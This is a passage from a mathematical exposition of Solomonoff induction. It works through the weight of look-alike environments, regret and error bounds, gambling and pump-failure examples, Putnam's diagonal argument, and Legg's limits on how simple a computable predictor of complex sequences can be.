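$$w(\mu)\ \ge\ 2^{-c}\,2^{-K(\mu\mid\nu)}\,w(\nu).$$

If the instructions take 20 bits, $\mu$ has at least about a millionth of the weight of $\nu$, ignoring the constant factor. This holds whether $\nu$ takes 50 bits to describe or 50,000. The inequality is only a lower bound, and $\mu$ may have more weight if it has a short description of its own that doesn't mention $\nu$.

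For a delayed look-alike, most of the extra bits go into stating $T$, the step at which it departs from $\nu$. For example, $\mu$ might copy a deterministic $\nu$ until step one million and then reverse every bit. Hutter gives an upper bound of $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, plus a constant, on the complexity of any number $n$. For a million this is about 29 bits plus the constant, and "10 to the power 6" is shorter still. If the reversal instead starts at a $T$ that takes 1,000 random bits to state, the instructions for turning $\nu$ into $\mu$ cannot be much shorter than 1,000 bits, because anyone who has both environments can recover $T$ by running them side by side until they disagree. This second look-alike has around $2^{-1000}$ times the weight of $\nu$, or one part in $10^{301}$.

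Such a $T$ is also about $10^{301}$ steps in the future, because every much smaller number has a shorter description. If the steps are seconds and the change comes within the present age of the universe, Hutter's bound is only about 70 bits plus the constant. A late date can still be simple, since $2^{1000}$ takes very few bits to state.

Exceptions can take many more bits to describe than a single change. Specifying 50 days among the first million on which a bridge fails, chosen without any pattern, takes about 780 bits. If the bridge instead fails on every power of ten from day 1,000 onwards, one short clause describes infinitely many failures.

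An environment can therefore produce data similar to $\nu$'s without having a similar description, and vice versa. "$\nu$ with every bit reversed" is very close to $\nu$ in description but produces different data from the first step. The look-alike with the random $T$ agrees with $\nu$ for longer than anyone could observe but has almost no weight. Look-alikes that are close to $\nu$ in both ways matter most, because they have appreciable weight and their data do not differ from $\nu$'s early on.

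### Doubt after $n$ identical observations

The universal mixture contains a delayed look-alike for every possible $T$. The probability it gives to a break in the pattern at step $n$ is the combined weight of the environments that break there, relative to all those that fit the data so far. Hutter proves bounds on this probability. If $x_{<n}$ is the data before step $n$ and $\bar x_n$ is a symbol other than the one that the pattern requires, then, up to constant factors,

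$$2^{-K(n)}\ \le\ \xi(\bar x_n\mid x_{<n})\ \le\ 2^{\,2Km(x_{1:n})-K(n)},$$

where $Km(x_{1:n})$ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the first $n$ symbols of the pattern. A fixed short program prints nothing but 1s, so for a run of identical observations the two sides differ only by a constant factor. The doubt is then of order $2^{-K(n)}$, as it was at the bridge.

The lower bound holds because we can put an instruction in front of any program that has printed the right symbols so far, telling the computer to "run what follows until it has printed $n-1$ symbols, then print the wrong one". This adds $K(n)$ bits plus a constant, so it divides the program's weight by about $2^{K(n)}$. Modifying every program that fits the data in this way gives a set of programs with at least $2^{-K(n)}$ of the total weight, up to a constant factor. The upper bound holds because a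 probability distribution over steps is also a code for steps. If the mixture gave a break at step $n$ much more probability than $2^{-K(n)}$, we could use it to describe $n$ in fewer than $K(n)$ bits.

The upper bound is much weaker for more complex patterns. Hutter notes that most of his conclusions also hold for any computable sequence, but the hidden constant then grows with the sequence's complexity. For a law of 200 bits, the upper bound contains a factor of $2^{400}$, so it stays above 1 and is uninformative until $K(n)$ exceeds 400 bits.

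Laplace's rule treats each day as a toss of a coin with an unknown bias. After $n$ days on which the sun has risen, it gives a probability of $1/(n+2)$ that the sun will fail to rise on the next. Laplace believed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days, which makes this probability 1 in 1,826,215. Under his rule, the probability falls smoothly as $n$ grows. Under a universal predictor, it is at most of order $1/n$ on most days, but it rises on days whose numbers have short descriptions.

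Hutter admits that this looks odd, but notes that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000, and that the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. The doubts at all the steps also have a finite sum, so large rises in doubt must be rare. If nobody knows exactly when the sequence began, the predictor has to average over possible starting dates, which smooths out the rises.

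The probability that a universal predictor gives to a law ever failing shrinks far more slowly than the probability it gives to the law failing at the next step. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that after $t$ observations the probability of the law ever failing is at least of order $2^{-m(t)}$, where $m(t)$ is the smallest complexity of any number from $t$ onwards. However large $t$ is, some later number, such as a tower of powers, has a very short description, so an environment that follows the law until that time and then breaks it still has substantial weight. The probability of the law ever failing goes to zero, as Blackwell and Dubins' theorem requires, but more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero.

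An observation that agrees with the favoured law can even lower the predictor's belief in it. Leike and Hutter give an example with the law "all ravens are black". They mix a small share of a universal prior with three hypotheses:

- Only things that are neither black nor ravens ever appear, with probability 1/2.
- Only black ravens ever appear, with probability 1/4.
- One black raven appears, followed by ravens of other colours for ever, with probability just under 1/4.

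The first two hypotheses are compatible with the law, so the initial belief in it is at least 75 per cent. Observing a black raven then rules out the hypothesis with no ravens. This leaves one hypothesis that satisfies the law and a look-alike that violates it. Their weights are nearly equal, so belief in the law falls to about one half.

### Two ways to favour $\nu$ and their effect on its copies

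A designer can raise the weight of $\nu$ without raising the weights of environments that resemble it. The following example is a calculation from the definitions, not a result from the literature. Suppose that on the original machine $K(\nu)=200$ and $K(\mu\mid\nu)=20$, and that $\mu$ has no shorter description than the one that goes through $\nu$. Ignoring the constant, $\mu$ has a complexity of 220 bits and about a millionth of the weight of $\nu$.

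If the designer mixes $\nu$ in directly with $q=1/1024$, almost all the weight goes to $\nu$. The regret bound rises by 10 bits in every environment other than $\nu$, so in $\mu$ it reaches 230 bits. If the designer instead makes $\nu$ a routine that programs can call with 10 bits, a program for $\mu$ needs only that call and the 20 bits of changes, so its bound drops to about 30 bits plus a constant. Giving the predictor old records that fit both environments has a similar effect, because such records leave the relative weights of $\nu$ and $\mu$ unchanged.

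| How the designer favours $\nu$ | Regret bound in $\nu$ (bits) | Regret bound in $\mu$ (bits, plus a constant) | Weight of $\nu$ divided by weight of $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 200 | 220 | $2^{20}$ |
| Direct mixing, $q=1/1024$ | 0.0014 | 230 | $2^{230}$ |
| A callable 10-bit routine | 10 | 30 | $2^{20}$ |
| Old records, after 199 bits of loss | 1 | 21 | $2^{20}$ |

The inequality $K(\mu)\le K(\nu)+K(\mu\mid\nu)+c$ holds on every universal machine, with a constant $c$ that may differ from machine to machine. It is consistent with the direct-mixing row, where $K(\nu)$ is close to zero and $K(\mu)$ is 230 bits even though $\mu$ is a small change to $\nu$. The 20 bits of changes are enough only for a program that can read the code of $\nu$, and on the directly mixed machine a program for $\mu$ has to include its own 200-bit copy of that code. Those 200 bits are part of $c$ if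 we measure $K(\mu\mid\nu)$ with readable code for $\nu$ supplied, and part of $K(\mu\mid\nu)$ if we supply only the machine's own very short program for $\nu$.

Direct mixing therefore suits a designer who believes that $\nu$ is either exactly right or uninformative about the truth. A callable routine better represents the belief that the truth may well be $\nu$ with an exception. Hutter recommends a similar approach to using background knowledge, putting it on an extra input tape and weighting each environment by its complexity given that knowledge.

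The choice also changes the doubt at each step. Hutter shows this on a small scale by giving half the prior weight to the hypothesis that the sun always rises and the other half to Laplace's rule. The doubt after $n$ sunrises is then $1/(n+2)^2$ instead of $1/(n+2)$, which for Laplace's number of days is about one in 3.3 trillion instead of one in 1.8 million. In the example with 200 bits, the doubt at step $n$ is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$ with the callable routine and $2^{-210-K(n)}$ with direct mixing, up to constant factors. Direct mixing leaves much less doubt that $\nu$ will continue, but the predictor can lose about 200 bits more if $\mu$ turns out to be true.

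## How much a passive predictor can lose in a look-alike

The prior weight of a look-alike limits how many bits a predictor can lose there. It doesn't determine whether the predictor loses them all at once or gradually, how many wrong guesses it makes, or how much money it loses. A case with only two hypotheses is small enough to work through completely.

### Sixteen marked days

Suppose the predictor watches a pump and records a 1 each day it fails. Under the favoured hypothesis $\nu$, the pump fails with probability 0.1 every day. Under the look-alike $\mu$, it fails with probability 0.1 on ordinary days and 0.9 on marked days, when the river is high. The predictor sees the river before each forecast. It doesn't have to predict the river too, because the error bounds still hold when such side information is taken as given, as Hutter explains in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence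 Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. The predictor gives $\mu$ a weight of $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, and gives $\nu$ the rest. A real universal mixture would contain other environments too, but including them here would only complicate the arithmetic.

On an ordinary day the two hypotheses make the same forecast, so the odds between them stay the same. On a marked day, a failure multiplies the odds in favour of $\mu$ by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence, and a day without a failure divides them by 9. If $\mu$ is true, a marked day yields on average

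$$0.9\times 3.17-0.1\times 3.17\approx 2.54\ \text{bits}.$$

$\mu$ starts 40 bits behind, so it needs about 16 marked days to catch up. The odds depend only on the number of marked days with a failure minus the number without. The table tracks this difference and the fortune of a gambler who knows $\mu$, starts with \$1 and reinvests everything at the predictor's odds.

| Lead of failures on marked days | Odds of $\mu$ against $\nu$ | Forecast of a failure on the next marked day | Gambler's fortune |
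|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1.1 trillion | 0.100 | \$1 |
| 5 | 1 to 19 million | 0.100 | \$59,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 315 | 0.103 | \$3.5 billion |
| 12 | 1 to 3.9 | 0.263 | \$225 billion |
| 13 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.658 | \$768 billion |
| 14 | 21 to 1 | 0.863 | \$1.05 trillion |
| 16 | 1,685 to 1 | 0.900 | \$1.10 trillion |

The forecasts hardly move until the lead reaches 10, even though each failure on a marked day multiplies the odds by 9. Someone who checked only the forecasts would conclude that the predictor was learning nothing. Over the next four failures, the forecast rises from 0.103 to 0.863.

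### What gamblers can win

On the first marked day, the gambler in the table puts 90 per cent of her money on a failure and 10 per cent on no failure. A failure multiplies her fortune by 9, and otherwise she keeps a ninth of it. After data $x$ she has $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ dollars, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}=\frac{w(\mu\mid x)}{w(\mu)},$$

so her fortune is exactly the factor by which the predictor has raised the weight of $\mu$. As that weight approaches 1, her fortune approaches its ceiling, here $2^{40}$ dollars or about \$1.1 trillion, and her winnings dry up because the predictor comes to agree with her.

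A bolder gambler can do better if she is lucky. If she stakes everything on a failure each marked day, she has about \$3 trillion after thirteen failures in a row, which happens with probability 0.25, and nothing if the pump works on any of those days. But no betting rule gives an average fortune above the ceiling. Let $\rho(x)$ be the product of the shares that a gambler placed on the outcomes that occurred. Her fortune is then $\rho(x)/\xi(x)$, which is at most $\rho(x)/(w(\mu)\mu(x))$. Averaging over the data that $\mu$ produces cancels $\mu(x)$ and leaves at most $1/w(\mu)$, because the values of $\rho(x)$ over all strings of a given length sum to at most 1. This bound applies to every gambler who neither borrows nor sees the outcomes in advance.

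Now suppose a more cautious customer buys one ticket on each marked day. The ticket pays one unit if the pump fails, and its price is the predictor's probability of a failure. On each of the first dozen or so marked days, she pays 0.1 for a ticket worth 0.9, so she expects to gain 0.8. Her expected gain per ticket then falls as the price rises. Her total expected profit over the whole future is 13.2 units. If $\mu$ had a weight of $2^{-80}$ instead, the reinvesting gambler's ceiling would rise from $10^{12}$ to $10^{24}$ dollars, while the ticket buyer's profit would only double, to about 26 units.

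If $\nu$ is deterministic, the whole loss can come on a single day. Suppose now that the pump never fails under $\nu$, but under $\mu$ it fails on every marked day and on no other. On the first marked day, the predictor assigns probability $2^{-40}$ to the failure and loses all 40 bits. From then on, it assigns probability 1 to $\mu$.

| If $\mu$ is true | $\nu$ gives failure a probability of 0.1 | $\nu$ rules failure out |
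|---|---|---|
| Total regret in the long run | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Most regret from a single day | 3.17 bits | 40 bits |
| Most a reinvested dollar can become | \$1.1 trillion | \$1.1 trillion |
| Expected profit on one ticket per marked day | 13.2 units | 1 unit |
| Expected number of extra wrong guesses | 13.1 | 1 |

The last row counts how many more wrong guesses the predictor makes than someone who knows $\mu$, if both always guess the outcome they think more likely. If the favoured hypothesis allows some chance of failure, the predictor avoids a sudden large loss of bits but repeats its mistake many more times, because each failure looks like ordinary bad luck.

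### General limits on errors

Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the expected sum of squared gaps between forecast and truth to $\tfrac12\ln(1/w(\mu))$. For a weight of $2^{-40}$, the limit is 13.9, and the noisy pump's expected sum is 10.2. Each gap above 0.4 adds at least 0.16 to the sum, so the theorem also limits the expected number of such gaps to 87, and the pump produces about 16.

These are averages over the data that $\mu$ could produce, and a particular run might be worse. Hutter reports a result showing that much worse runs are unlikely. The gap at each step is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities assigned by $\mu$ and by the predictor. The chance that the total of these gaps exceeds $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ by more than $c$ is at most $e^{-c/2}$, or under 1 per cent for $c=10$.

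A finite total of squared gaps still doesn't guarantee a finite number of wrong guesses. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of an informed predictor that errs at step $n$ with probability about $1/n^2$ while the universal one errs with probability about $1/n$. The squared gaps have a finite sum. So do the informed predictor's expected errors, but the universal predictor's would add up to infinity. Solomonoff's theorem alone doesn't rule this out, but Hutter's bound on the excess loss from decisions does. For wrong guesses it has a slightly tighter form. Write $D=\ln(1/w(\mu))$, and let $E_\mu$ and $E_\xi$ be the expected numbers of wrong guesses by the informed and the universal predictor up to some step. Then

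$$E_\xi-E_\mu\ \le\ D+\sqrt{4E_\mu D+D^2}.$$

If the informed predictor makes finitely many errors in total, so does the universal one.

If $\mu$ is deterministic, the informed predictor never errs, and a tighter bound holds for the mixture predictor. Whenever the mixture predictor guesses wrong, it gave the true outcome a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the data so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and never falls below $w(\mu)$, so the mixture predictor makes at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ wrong guesses. In this case the limit is 40, compared with 55 from the general formula.

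Hutter shows that no predictor could improve on this in general. For example, a mixture might contain $2^{40}$ equally weighted sequences that between them begin with every possible string of 40 bits. Whatever a deterministic predictor guesses, one of these sequences makes all 40 guesses wrong. In the deterministic pump example, one failure identifies the environment because there is only one look-alike. If the mixture contains many look-alikes, each with its own exceptions, the first exception may leave many candidates that disagree about the next. With the usual weights, the limit is about $K(\mu)$ wrong guesses. Hutter (2006) notes in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that, by a counting argument, a number of errors of this order is unavoidable for most environments.

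When the environment is random, the bound can be much too high. After 100 marked days, the informed predictor has made about 10 wrong guesses on them, and the bound on the universal predictor's extra errors is 71. After 10,000 marked days, the bound is 362. The real excess is about 13 in both cases, because the universal predictor has already learnt what to guess. Hutter also shows that if the true probability of a 1 always differs from one half by more than some fixed $\varepsilon$, as it does here, the excess never exceeds $D/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 173 for the pump.

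All these bounds assume that the forecasts don't influence what happens and that $\mu$ is in the mixture. The second assumption can be relaxed slightly. If $\mu$ is missing but the mixture contains an environment so close to it that the expected evidence distinguishing the two never exceeds $c$ (in natural-logarithm units), then $D$ rises only by $c$.

Another predictor could have fewer expected errors than the mixture in $\mu$, but Hutter proves that it must then have more in some other environment. If the designer gave $\mu$ and $\nu$ equal weight and had the predictor break ties with a coin flip, the expected number of extra wrong guesses would fall from 13.1 to 0.6 in $\mu$ and rise from almost zero to 0.6 in $\nu$. This change would reduce the average number of errors only if $\mu$ is true more than about one time in twenty-one.

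### The timing of the losses

None of these sums depends on when the marked days fall. If they are days 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on, the sixteenth is day $10^{18}$, and the predictor is still about as far from the right forecast on day $10^{10}$ as on day 1,000. Hutter says his total bounds give "no guarantee on the next instance".

A long run of good forecasts doesn't reduce how much the predictor can still lose either. The proof of the regret bound also works from any later starting point, with the current weight of $\mu$ in place of the prior weight, so after data $x$ the remaining regret is at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu\mid x))$. Ordinary days don't change the weight of $\mu$, so the predictor can still lose all 40 bits after a million of them.

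Experience can remove the part of the loss that comes from not knowing $\nu$. Hutter shows that, with the usual weights, the expected total of all future gaps after $n$ observations $x$, measured with square roots as above, is at most $(K(\mu\mid x)+K(n))\ln 2$, plus a constant. His example is a camera that records the same image forever. If the image takes a million bits to describe, the bound on total loss allows nearly a million errors, but after seeing the image once, a predictor has almost nothing left to learn. In a look-alike, a predictor can learn $\nu$ from the records as completely as it learns the camera's image, but the records contain nothing about exceptions that haven't happened yet, so the bits that describe those exceptions stay in the bound.

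The same error can cost very different amounts on different days. Suppose the ticket seller must accept orders of any size. A rich customer buys nothing on ordinary days and a million tickets on the first marked day, paying 100,000 units for an expected profit of 800,000. The predictor's expected regret that day is the usual 2.54 bits, as it would have been if nobody had bought a ticket. This is consistent with the ceiling on a gambler's fortune, because the weight of $\mu$ limits only how many times she can multiply her money. Someone with one unit to spend could have bought only ten tickets. The ceiling doesn't limit how many units a customer can win if she starts with a large enough fortune.

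The stakes can be unequal without anyone arranging them. A pump failure is a nuisance when the river is low but floods the town when the river is high. Suppose a flood costs 100 and hiring a spare pump for the day costs 20. The town hires the spare whenever the forecast of a failure exceeds 0.2, which on marked days doesn't happen until the lead reaches 12. Until then, the town expects to lose 90 on each marked day instead of 20. The expected extra cost over all marked days is about 1,060. If both costs were a thousand times larger, the extra cost would be too, but the regret in bits would stay the same.

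If the cost of a flood rises and nothing else changes, the town does better with the noisy favourite than with the deterministic one. Once a flood costs more than 200, the noisy favourite's forecast of 0.1 is enough to justify hiring the spare pump, so the town is safe from the first marked day onward. With the deterministic favourite, which rules failure out, the forecast on that day is $2^{-40}$, and the town would hire the spare only if a flood cost more than about 22 trillion.

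### Does it help to cap the stakes?

A bookmaker's natural defence is to refuse large bets. Suppose she sells at most one ticket per day and $\mu$ is deterministic. A ticket that is certain to pay off yields a profit of $1-p$ at a price of $p$. This profit is at most $-\ln p$, and these logarithms add up to at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. A customer who knows $\mu$ can therefore never make more than 27.7 units in total, regardless of when the exceptions come. With a cap of $M$ tickets per day, the limit is $27.7M$. A cap also limits the loss in random environments if the loss at each step is the log loss times a capped multiplier. The expected regret at each step is never negative, so the expected total is at most 40 bits times the cap.

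For games with a fixed stake, Hutter shows that the universal predictor's average profit per round approaches the informed player's. His example uses two dice, one with two white and four black faces and the other with four white and two black. A dealer chooses the die for each round by a deterministic rule. The player pays \$3 to bet on a colour and receives \$5 if it comes up. A player who knows the rule earns an average of 33 cents per round. Betting according to the universal predictor guarantees a positive expected total profit after about $229\,K(\mu)$ rounds, or about 9,150 rounds for a 40-bit rule. Before then, the inequality behind this result allows an expected loss of up to about \$840, around round 2,060.

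Suppose the dealer uses the mostly black die for a million rounds and then switches to a complicated rule, and the predictor still gives this possibility a weight of $2^{-40}$ at the switch. By then the player has won about \$333,000, so a dip of \$840 is negligible. If the dealer can also multiply the stakes by a thousand at the switch, the dip can reach \$840,000, which exceeds the earlier winnings. A cap on the stakes that holds from the beginning prevents this.

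But in some random environments, even capped stakes don't cap the total. Hutter describes a pair of hypotheses for which the excess number of errors grows forever. The calculation here uses a variant with smaller gaps at the start. From step $t=10$ onwards, let a coin land heads with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon_t$ under $\mu$ and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon_t$ under $\nu$, where

$$\varepsilon_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt t\,\ln t}.$$

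The evidence per toss is proportional to $\varepsilon_t^2$, and the sum of these squares is finite. If $\mu$ is true, the entire infinite sequence of tosses yields only about 5 bits of evidence on average, so a predictor that starts 40 bits in favour of $\nu$ will almost certainly favour it forever. But the expected profit on a one-unit ticket for heads is $2\varepsilon_t$, and the sum of these profits grows without bound. A customer who buys one ticket per toss expects to be about 350 units ahead after a million tosses and about 2,490 after a hundred million.

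This loss is less alarming than it sounds. The standard deviation of the customer's winnings is about 500 units after a million tosses and 5,000 after a hundred million. Her expected profit keeps growing, but more slowly than the standard deviation, and neither she nor the bookmaker could tell from the accounts that either had an advantage. If she reinvested her winnings in proportion to the true probabilities, she would double her money only about five times on average, however long she played.

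A bookmaker who wants a firm limit can get one by restricting the stakes over time as well as on each day. If $s_t$ is the number of tickets at step $t$, Solomonoff's theorem and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

$$\text{expected total loss}\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum_t s_t^2}\ \cdot\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\frac1{w(\mu)}}.$$

For a weight of $2^{-40}$, the second factor is 3.7. A customer with sixteen one-unit tickets can therefore expect to make at most 15 units, wherever she places them, which is close to what she can actually make from the pump. This guarantee requires the stakes to shrink eventually, so the bookmaker does less and less business based on the forecasts.

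Any such limit has to cover all customers together, since a thousand people who each buy one ticket on the same day cost the bookmaker as much as one person who buys a thousand. It also requires somebody who can turn business away, but the town cannot choose how much damage a flood will do. If a single flood would ruin the town, a guarantee of at most 40 wrong guesses is of little use.

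## Environments built to defeat the predictor

The pump and the bridge behave the same way whatever the predictor forecasts. An opponent who sees each forecast before she chooses the next observation can do more damage, because she can make every forecast fail. The predictor's prior protects it only if a program could have produced the opponent's sequence, which depends on whether a program can calculate the forecasts.

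### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg reconstructs it, Putnam wanted an inductive method to detect every computable pattern eventually and to be computable itself, but no method can do both. For any computable predictor $p$, we can compute a sequence that defeats it. The next bit is a 1 if $p$ gives a 1 a probability of at most one half, and a 0 otherwise. The predictor never gives more than one half to the bit that appears, so it loses at least 1 bit at every step, which is no better than always forecasting one half.

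A program can print this sequence by running $p$ and choosing the less likely bit each time. It needs only $p$ and a few fixed instructions, so the complexity of the sequence is at most $K(p)+c$. A universal predictor therefore gives the sequence a weight of at least $2^{-K(p)-c}$, which is substantial if $p$ is simple. If $p$ takes 500 bits to describe, then $p$ loses at least a million bits in the first million steps, while the universal predictor loses at most $500+c$ bits.

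Laplace's rule, for example, gives a 1 the probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ bits, of which $k$ were 1s. Putnam's construction then produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. Laplace's rule never learns this pattern, because it only counts how often each bit has appeared.

### A version that resembles the favoured hypothesis

Putnam's sequence usually looks nothing like the hypothesis that the predictor $p$ favours, because it departs from that hypothesis as soon as $p$ starts to favour it. A small change makes the sequence resemble the hypothesis. Suppose the favoured hypothesis is "always 1", and the opponent prints a 1 unless $p$ gives 1 a probability above 99 per cent, in which case she prints a 0. The predictor loses more than 6.6 bits on each 0. If $p$ exceeds 99 per cent only finitely often, the sequence eventually consists only of 1s, yet from then on the probability that $p$ gives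 to 1 stays at or below 99 per cent. Either way, $p$ loses at least 0.0145 bits at every step.

Against Laplace's rule, this opponent prints a 0 on exactly every hundredth step, just after the rule's confidence in a 1 has passed 99 per cent. Always guessing 1 would be right 99 per cent of the time, yet Laplace's rule loses about 81,000 bits in the first million steps. A higher threshold makes the exceptions rarer but increases the loss from each one. A universal predictor loses only a fixed number of bits, because a very short program can generate this sequence.

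The opponent needs little more than a copy of $p$ and enough computing time to run it, since choosing the less likely bit is trivial once she has the forecast.

### How complex a good predictor must be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg works out how much a computable predictor can learn despite Putnam's argument. He defines a predictor as learning a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses on it. By this definition, some very simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s.

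But a simple predictor cannot learn every sequence up to a high complexity. Suppose $p$ learns all sequences with a complexity of at most $n$ bits. It doesn't learn the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it, so that sequence must have a complexity above $n$. The complexity is also at most $K(p)+c$, and therefore

$$K(p)\ >\ n-c .$$

Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits is enough to learn every infinite sequence printed by a program of up to $n$ bits. Let $h$ be the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print infinite sequences. The predictor stores $h$. To forecast bit $k+1$, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits. It then predicts bit $k+1$ of the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the $k$ bits seen so far. For large enough $k$, only the $h$ programs that print forever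 print $k+1$ bits, so the predictor eventually follows a correct one. Storing $h$ takes about $n$ bits plus a term of order $\log n$.

The sequences that require complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. If some program prints the $n$-th bit of a sequence within $2^n$ steps, for all large $n$, then one fixed and simple predictor learns the sequence, however complex the sequence is. This predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. An opponent who wants to defeat it forever must sometimes use at least $2^n$ steps to compute the $n$-th bit, which is about $10^{30}$ steps for the hundredth bit. Legg adds that one can replace $2^n$ with a computable function that grows faster. Defeating a fast predictor, such as Laplace's rule, still takes little computation.

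Mathematical proof is of limited use for finding powerful predictors. Legg proves that any consistent formal system able to state the claim "this predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n" has a limit on n, above which it cannot prove the claim for any particular predictor. He estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

A predictor can avoid Putnam's argument by competing with fewer rivals. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, constructs a computable predictor that competes on every sequence with all primitive-recursive forecasters. These are, roughly, programs in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop begins. As the number of steps grows, the predictor's excess of wrong guesses per step over any such rival goes to zero. Putnam's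 construction still defeats Leshem's predictor, but no primitive-recursive forecaster can predict the resulting sequence perfectly, because the total excess would then grow in proportion to the number of steps. Leshem's guarantee is for the worst case, which is a different standard from good performance weighted by a prior.

### Why the ideal predictor escapes

One can also define Putnam's sequence for the universal predictor $\xi$, by always choosing a bit to which $\xi$ gives probability at most one half. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit. If a program could print this sequence, the total loss could never exceed the sequence's complexity, so no program can print it. The construction relies on $\xi$'s forecasts, which no program can calculate.

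Sterkenburg proves that the universal forecasts are not even lower semicomputable, using an opponent who waits before printing a 0. Suppose a program could print estimates that rise towards each forecast. An opponent could then search for a number of further 1s after which an estimate for the next 1 exceeds one half, print that many 1s and then a 0, and start again. Her search always succeeds, because $\xi$ learns any sequence that eventually continues with 1s forever. The resulting sequence is computable, yet $\xi$ gives a probability below one half to infinitely many of its bits, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

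An opponent could produce Putnam's sequence for $\xi$ if she had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. The oracle would let her calculate $\xi$'s forecasts as accurately as she liked. A designer might respond by building a new predictor that mixes all the environments computable with such a device, but an opponent with a stronger oracle could defeat that predictor too. Sterkenburg notes that the same argument works at every further level.

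No system that somebody builds has this protection. Anyone who forecasts by approximating $\xi$ has to stop and use the current estimate. If a program determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and an ordinary program can defeat it.

### Can bets on a fair coin punish it forever?

In an online dispute about Solomonoff induction, one side proposed exploiting the predictor with a fair coin. Before each toss, the predictor can accept a bet that wins 1 point on heads and loses 1.000001 points on tails. It accepts whenever its forecast gives the bet a positive expected value. The proposer suspected that small errors in the forecasts would make it accept infinitely often, losing on average each time. The other side replied that only an uncomputable environment could beat the predictor consistently.

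The mixture contains the fair coin itself as an environment, so it doesn't matter that no program is likely to print the particular run of tosses. To accept the bet, the predictor must give heads a probability about 0.00000025 above one half. If the coin has a weight of $2^{-10}$, Solomonoff's limit on the sum of the squared gaps is about 3.5, so the expected number of accepted bets is at most 55 trillion. Each bet loses half a millionth of a point on average, so the expected loss is at most 28 million points. These limits are generous but finite, and with probability 1 the predictor eventually stops accepting.

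If the bookmaker's margin instead shrinks over time, Solomonoff's limit allows infinitely many accepted bets, because ever smaller gaps are enough for the predictor to accept. The total expected loss can still be small. It is below 0.83 points if the extra loss on tails is $1/n^2$ points on the $n$-th toss.

The bookmaker could do better by tailoring each bet to the predictor's current error, but she would need to know whether the forecast is above or below one half, and no program can always determine this. Even with an oracle that could, her average profit per toss would shrink toward zero. If she buys one ticket per toss at the predictor's own prices, the limit for capped stakes implies an expected profit of at most about 1,860 units after a million tosses, or less than 0.002 per toss. The reply is therefore right about any fixed margin, although the original suspicion may be right about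 margins that shrink.

### Patterns within arbitrary data

Sometimes only part of the data follows a computable rule. Suppose every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while an opponent chooses the odd-numbered bits by any means, including an oracle. There may be no computable environment that produces the whole sequence, in which case Solomonoff's theorem doesn't apply. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, ask whether a universal predictor still learns to predict the copied bits. Their practical motive is classification, where the labels may follow a simple rule even if the images being labelled don't.

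The answer depends on normalisation. The mixture $\xi$ over semimeasures loses some probability at each step to programs that print nothing more. Solomonoff's remedy was to divide by the probability that remains:

$$\xi_{\text{norm}}(1\mid x)=\frac{\xi(x1)}{\xi(x0)+\xi(x1)} .$$

Let $f$ be a program that reads the data so far and either forecasts the next bit or abstains. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if $f$ always halts on the actual data, makes infinitely many forecasts and is never wrong, then the probability $\xi_{\text{norm}}$ assigns to the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions where $f$ makes a forecast. This holds however the opponent chooses the other bits.

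The proof compares the programs that print the wrong bit at such a position with those that print the right one. Running $f$ reveals the first wrong bit, so one can stop a faulty program there and treat it as a description of the finite string printed so far. The total probability of the wrong continuation is then at most of order $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of that string. Changing the string's last bit to the right one alters $K$ by at most a constant. But the probability of the right continuation also includes programs that go on printing, and by a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, this probability eventually exceeds any constant multiple of $2^{-K}$. The wrong bit's share of the total probability therefore goes to zero.

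Without normalisation the result fails, because an opponent can construct a string after which $\xi$ puts almost all its probability on the data ending. The opponent fixes a number $n$ and starts with the empty string. Whenever $\xi$ gives one of the two possible continuations a probability above $2^{-n}$, the opponent appends the other bit. Each round removes at least $2^{-n}$ of the probability, so the process ends with a string $z$ that has no continuation above $2^{-n}$. The string $z$ has a probability of at least order $2^{-K(n)}$, since the process requires only $n$ as input. For $n=1000$, $\xi$ therefore gives any further bit after $z$ a conditional probability of at most about $2^{-979}$, up to a constant factor.

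Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together and write every bit twice. The resulting sequence obeys the copying rule, but the unnormalised probability of a correct copy doesn't converge to 1, though it stays above some positive constant. No ordinary program can print the sequence, because $\xi$ would then learn it.

Normalisation restores convergence, but Lattimore and colleagues leave open whether it also restores a bound on regret, with the total error at the selected positions at most proportional to the complexity of $f$. Without such a bound, an opponent who controls the other bits might be able to delay learning for a very long time, or cause unlimited total loss through ever smaller errors. They also suspect that the theorem fails if $f$ may abstain by running forever, since nobody could then check which positions the rule covers.

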